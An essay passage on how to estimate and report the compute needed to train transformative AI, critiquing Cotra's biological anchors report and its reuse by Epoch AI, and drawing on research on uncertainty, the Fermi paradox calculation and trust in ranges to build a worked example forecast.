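She was also right to worry about the graphs. Her plotting software gave every curve the same total area, so when she reduced the probability of affordable amounts of compute, the lifetime curve became narrower and taller, as if the evidence had favoured it. Another graph includes a curve for the 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough, which she drew only to make the areas add up. Its position has no meaning. The text explains both points, but readers who see only the graphs would probably misread them.

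### One number inside another model

Numbers also lose their context when researchers reuse them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation could affect the economy, which requires a figure for the compute needed to train AI that can do every task. It uses 1e36.5 effective FLOP, which it describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. It allows a range of 1e33 to 1e41, based on her distribution, but shows no calculation for the central figure.

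The 1e36.5 figure is hard to reproduce. Cotra's rounded medians average about 1e34.6 with her weights, and the median of her mixture is close to that, so the figure is about 2 orders of magnitude higher than either. It is closer to the 1e36 that Davidson used, which Epoch AI cites when discussing a different input. The range is also lopsided, since its lower end is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon estimates, which Cotra gave a combined weight of 25%.

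The units also differ, because Cotra's figures are based on the methods of 2020, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to the software of 2025. If algorithms improved 3x a year, five years of progress would reduce the requirement by about 2.4 OOM, and Epoch AI doesn't mention any such conversion in its explanation of the figure. Together, the two differences come to more than 4 OOM, or about four years at the recent pace of growth. Some of this gap may be deliberate, since automating every task is harder than transforming the economy, but a reader can't tell how much.

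Cotra's assumptions about the brain have spread in a similar way. To estimate the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, Epoch AI started from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s and raised it by 1 to 2 orders of magnitude because the brain is efficient. An error in the brain figure would therefore affect the new model's estimates of both training compute and running compute.

### Do caveats make a weak estimate more convincing?

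Yudkowsky thought that even readers of the full report would be misled, because he expected a long, careful report full of alternative calculations to give the whole exercise more authority. He didn't think several calculations were better for readers than one, though he wished he could say so. He thought anyone facing this much uncertainty should throw the estimate out and start again.

There is a little evidence that caveats can have this effect. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. They rated scientists as more trustworthy, but no more or less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own study. However, trusting a scientist more is different from relying more on the scientist's number, and a news article is very different from a report as long as Cotra's.

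One forum commenter followed a rule much like Yudkowsky's and withheld a market forecast because reasonable assumptions gave answers more than 3 OOM apart. That makes sense for a market, since an investor can't use a forecast that sales will be between $1 million and $1 billion. An uncertainty of 3 OOM in training compute matters less, because it would usually shift the forecast date of transformative AI by less than a decade. A forecast with an error of that size can still be useful to someone who assumed that transformative AI was a century away.

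Discarding the estimate also doesn't remove the uncertainty. People who have to plan for AI will still use some date, and nobody can correct it unless the reasoning behind it is published. Crox could find the error in algorithmic progress because Cotra and Davidson had written down their growth rates. Yudkowsky's objection is a better argument against giving a weak estimate a prominent headline than against publishing it.

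### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky preferred to use Cotra's report to set limits on which probabilities were defensible, because its framework omits factors that he considered almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of getting suitable training data and the possibility of a breakthrough in algorithms. He contrasted it with a climate model, in which scientists estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combine the estimates into a best guess.

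| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky wrote that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate this into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought people predicting something so dramatic carried a burden of proof. He disclosed this adjustment, so readers who disagree about the burden of proof can undo it.

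Stating a range of defensible probabilities is more honest than stating a single year, but the range can also be wrong. Karnofsky thought Cotra's growth rates could be improved a lot, but he did not expect this to change the overall picture radically. With Crox's growth rates alone, Davidson's model dates full economic automation to late 2034. That would put the probability by 2036 above 50%, outside the range Karnofsky could sympathise with.

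His lower limits for 2060 and 2100 have held up better, because they use the estimate as an upper bound in the sense Kosoy described. Such a bound can support a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by some year, provided that the method would work and that nothing besides compute delays it. It gives much weaker grounds for ruling out an early date, because somebody may find a method that needs far less compute. Forecasters who use an estimate as a bound should say whether they mean an upper or a lower bound.

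### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

A forecaster who multiplies single best guesses gets a single answer, and calling it "only an order-of-magnitude estimate" doesn't fix that. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how badly this method can go wrong in the search for extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has detected other civilisations when our galaxy has so many stars that they seem bound to exist.

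The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

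Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor at random from its range many times and multiplied the results. Of the simulated galaxies, 21.45% were empty, because quite often several factors are small together, which makes the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a minority of galaxies with very large numbers of civilisations pull that average up, and the median is only about 9.

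Using best guesses treats every factor as if it were known exactly, which is an easy mistake to make with compute. In the running example, the median requirement is 1e26 FLOP and the total spread is 1.87 OOM, so there is about a 30% chance that 1e25 FLOP would be enough. A developer who can afford only 1e25 FLOP ($100 million at 2020 prices) and looks only at the median might wrongly conclude that the project is out of reach.

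Sandberg and colleagues also applied their method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven factors. Because they were extremely unsure how often life begins, they gave that rate a spread of 50 OOM. The resulting distribution had a mean of 27 million civilisations but a median of 0.32. It gave a 52% chance that the expected number is below one, which they treated as roughly the chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

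The chance of an expected number below one was still 41% when all the other factors were set to the most optimistic values in the literature, with no uncertainty. This kind of check is useful for any forecast because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the inputs that people are most likely to dispute.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also uses a method that might suit forecasters who distrust their own error bars. It repeatedly picks one published estimate at random for each factor and multiplies them together. This gave a 30% chance that the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy was below one, although 64% of the original published answers were above 100. Forecasters could recombine published estimates of brain compute, training data and algorithmic progress in the same way. The resulting range would still be too narrow if everyone had copied the same few sources, as AI forecasters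 often do.

### Median, mean or probability

If the logarithm of an estimate follows a bell curve, the estimate is lognormal, and its mean lies above its median by

gap in OOM = (ln 10 / 2) × spread² ≈ 1.15 × spread²

With a spread of 0.3 OOM, the mean is only 0.1 OOM above the median, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster reports. With a spread of 2 OOM, the mean is 4.6 OOM above the median, or about 40,000 times as large.

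In the running example, the mean is 1.15 × 3.5 ≈ 4 OOM above the median. The median is 1e26 FLOP, or $1 billion at 2020 prices, and the mean is about 1e30 FLOP, or roughly $11 trillion. The mean lies well above the top of the 80% interval, and the true requirement has less than a 2% chance of being that high.

The mean also depends heavily on very unlikely outcomes. Suppose a developer would abandon the project if it cost more than $1 trillion. This limit excludes only the most expensive 5% of cases, but it reduces the developer's average spending from $11 trillion to a little under $40 billion. Anyone who reports a mean should therefore say where the distribution stops and why.

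The best way to report a forecast date is as a median with an 80% interval. A mean date is often impossible to calculate, because many forecasters leave some chance that the event never happens. Cotra, for example, puts 10% on "none of the anchors", which has no date, but the median is still well defined. Somebody deciding whether to fund a training run instead needs the probability that the budget would be enough. The mean cost is useful to somebody who has promised to pay for the run whatever it costs.

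### How readers respond to ranges

Forecasters may leave out the interval because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Psychologists have tested this fear in experiments, and report the effects as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined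 effects from all four experiments, compared with showing the number alone.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A numerical range therefore reduces trust very little, and less than a vague warning does. One experiment also compared different ways of giving the numbers. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw the central estimate with both ends of the range, but it did fall when they saw the range alone or a figure with a plus-or-minus sign. Adding the word "estimated" did not make the number seem less certain.

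van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the rate of 3.9% thought the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

Results for forecasts are similar. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about a COVID-19 statistic. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no significant effect on trust in the source. They also showed 2,309 people in Britain either an estimate of recent deaths or a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either case, but a verbal warning reduced trust in the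 numbers (d = 0.25).

In the Norwegian trial in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, a margin of error combined with plain language made health information seem less trustworthy. The effect was much smaller in the American trial and not statistically significant. Across studies, though, large losses of trust look unlikely. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no effect either way.

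Disagreement between experts may be harder to communicate than gaps in knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting a lack of consensus had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). Both effects are too small to justify hiding either kind of uncertainty.

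### Do readers understand the range?

Keeping readers' trust is only useful if they also take in the uncertainty, and the evidence on whether they do is less encouraging. In Kerr's British study, people who saw the range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. In one of the 2020 experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suggested that people couldn't tell without context whether a range was wide or narrow.

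This is a serious problem for compute forecasts. One of the wider ranges in these experiments, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, covers about 1.1 OOM. The 80% interval in the running example covers 4.8 OOM, and most people have no feeling for the difference between 4e23 and 2.5e28 FLOP. Forecasters can translate the interval into money and years. Readers can much more easily recognise "between $4 million and $250 billion" as a very wide range.

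Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers, because even official scales define them differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% on the European Food Safety Authority's scale, 66–100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's, and 60–90% on NATO's.

Putting the definition in a separate table doesn't help much either. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to interpret sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. When the sentence had no numbers, the ranges people gave overlapped the official meaning by 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the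 phrase, made little difference. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened the link to such a table only one time in eight.

The estimate should appear in the same sentence as its interval and the main condition it depends on, so that someone who copies the number is likely to copy them too. A caveat in an appendix is probably at least as easy to miss as a definition behind a link.

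Including the interval may also protect readers' trust in the forecaster when the estimate changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. Communicating uncertainty from the start protected the authority against a loss of trust when the finding changed. This matters especially for compute forecasters, who often revise their dates.

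The wording of the question can also affect the forecaster's own interval. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, people gave wider ranges when researchers asked for surprising values than when they asked for probable ones. The difference was small to medium for COVID-19 (d = 0.33) and large for house prices (d = 0.85). A wider range isn't always more accurate, but people's ranges are usually too narrow, and asking "what result would surprise me?" is an easy way to widen them.

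### A worked report

A forecaster could write up the running example as follows, using the same numbers as before and invented descriptions and sources. The forecaster wants to estimate the compute needed to train a system for a long, complicated job, and starts from an existing system that does a simpler version of it.

| Factor | Median (OOM) | 80% interval (OOM) | Source | Suspected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
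| Training the existing system | 24 | Treated as exact | Developer's own figure | None known |
| A larger model | +1 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Tests at several model sizes | None known |
| More experience for longer tasks | +3 | +1.1 to +4.9 | Analogy with two older systems | Perhaps too high |
| Savings from reusing a trained model | −2 | −3.3 to −0.7 | Three small experiments | Direction unclear |
| Total, if errors are independent | 26 | 23.6 to 28.4 | | Perhaps too high |

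The last column is for suspicions that the forecaster can't put a number on. Here, the forecaster collected reasons why longer tasks might need more experience but did not look as hard for reasons why they might need less. If the forecaster were confident that the median of +3 was too high, they should lower it instead of adding a warning.

The total spread of 1.87 OOM assumes independent errors, but the last two adjustments both depend on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. If they carry over well, the new system will need less extra experience and reusing a trained model will save more, so both adjustments will make the estimate too high. A correlation of 0.5 between these two errors would raise the total spread to about 2.24 OOM and widen the interval to between 1e23.1 and 1e28.9 FLOP. The report should give both intervals and label the correlation as a guess.

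A sensitivity analysis shows how far the answer moves when one input changes and the others stay at their medians:

| Factor moved to each end of its interval | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A larger model | 1e25.4 to 1e26.6 |
| More experience for longer tasks | 1e24.1 to 1e27.9 |
| Savings from reusing a trained model | 1e24.7 to 1e27.3 |

The amount of experience accounts for about 64% of the variance. It also has the weakest source, which readers could not learn from the total alone. Each of these ranges is narrower than the full interval because it reflects error in only one factor.

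The forecaster should then list what the estimate leaves out. It covers a single successful training run, so it excludes failed attempts, the compute used to run the finished system, and the time needed to collect data or find a suitable design. It also assumes that existing methods would work at a larger scale.

If the largest training run anybody can afford today is 1e24 FLOP, the median requirement is 2 OOM larger and the top of the interval is 4.4 OOM larger. Converting these gaps into dates requires a growth rate, and because forecasters have misjudged growth rates badly, the report should show at least two.

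| Growth in effective compute | Wait at the median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 OOM a year | 5 years | Affordable now to 11 years |
| 1.03 OOM a year | 2 years | Affordable now to 4 years |

There is about a 14% chance that the compute is already affordable. If developers have been trying to build this system without success, the forecaster could lower that probability, as Cotra did for the lifetime estimate. The forecaster should then say how much they lowered it and also show the result without the change.

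Most people will see only a one- or two-sentence summary of the estimate, so the forecaster should write it personally.

| Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|
| "Training this system will take 1e26 FLOP, which will be affordable in five years." | "Training this system would take about 1e26 FLOP, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 4e23 and 2.5e28. That much compute will probably become affordable in two to five years, but it could be affordable now or take more than a decade. The main unknown is how much experience the system needs." |

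The poor version has the same median, and its arithmetic is correct. But a reader couldn't tell from it that a requirement 100 times larger or smaller would be unsurprising, or that the five-year figure assumes one of two very different growth rates.

The forecaster should also say what evidence would change the estimate. The most valuable test would be to train small models on tasks of increasing length and measure how much extra experience they need. If this showed that the second adjustment should be +2 instead of +3, the median would fall to 1e25 FLOP. Knowing that adjustment exactly would reduce the total spread from 1.87 to 1.12 OOM, and the interval would extend 1.4 OOM on either side of the new median. If a developer built the system with 1e25 FLOP, the requirement could be no higher than that. A failed attempt with 1e27 FLOP would be weaker evidence that the requirement is higher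 than 1e27, since the developer might have had enough compute but chosen the wrong design.
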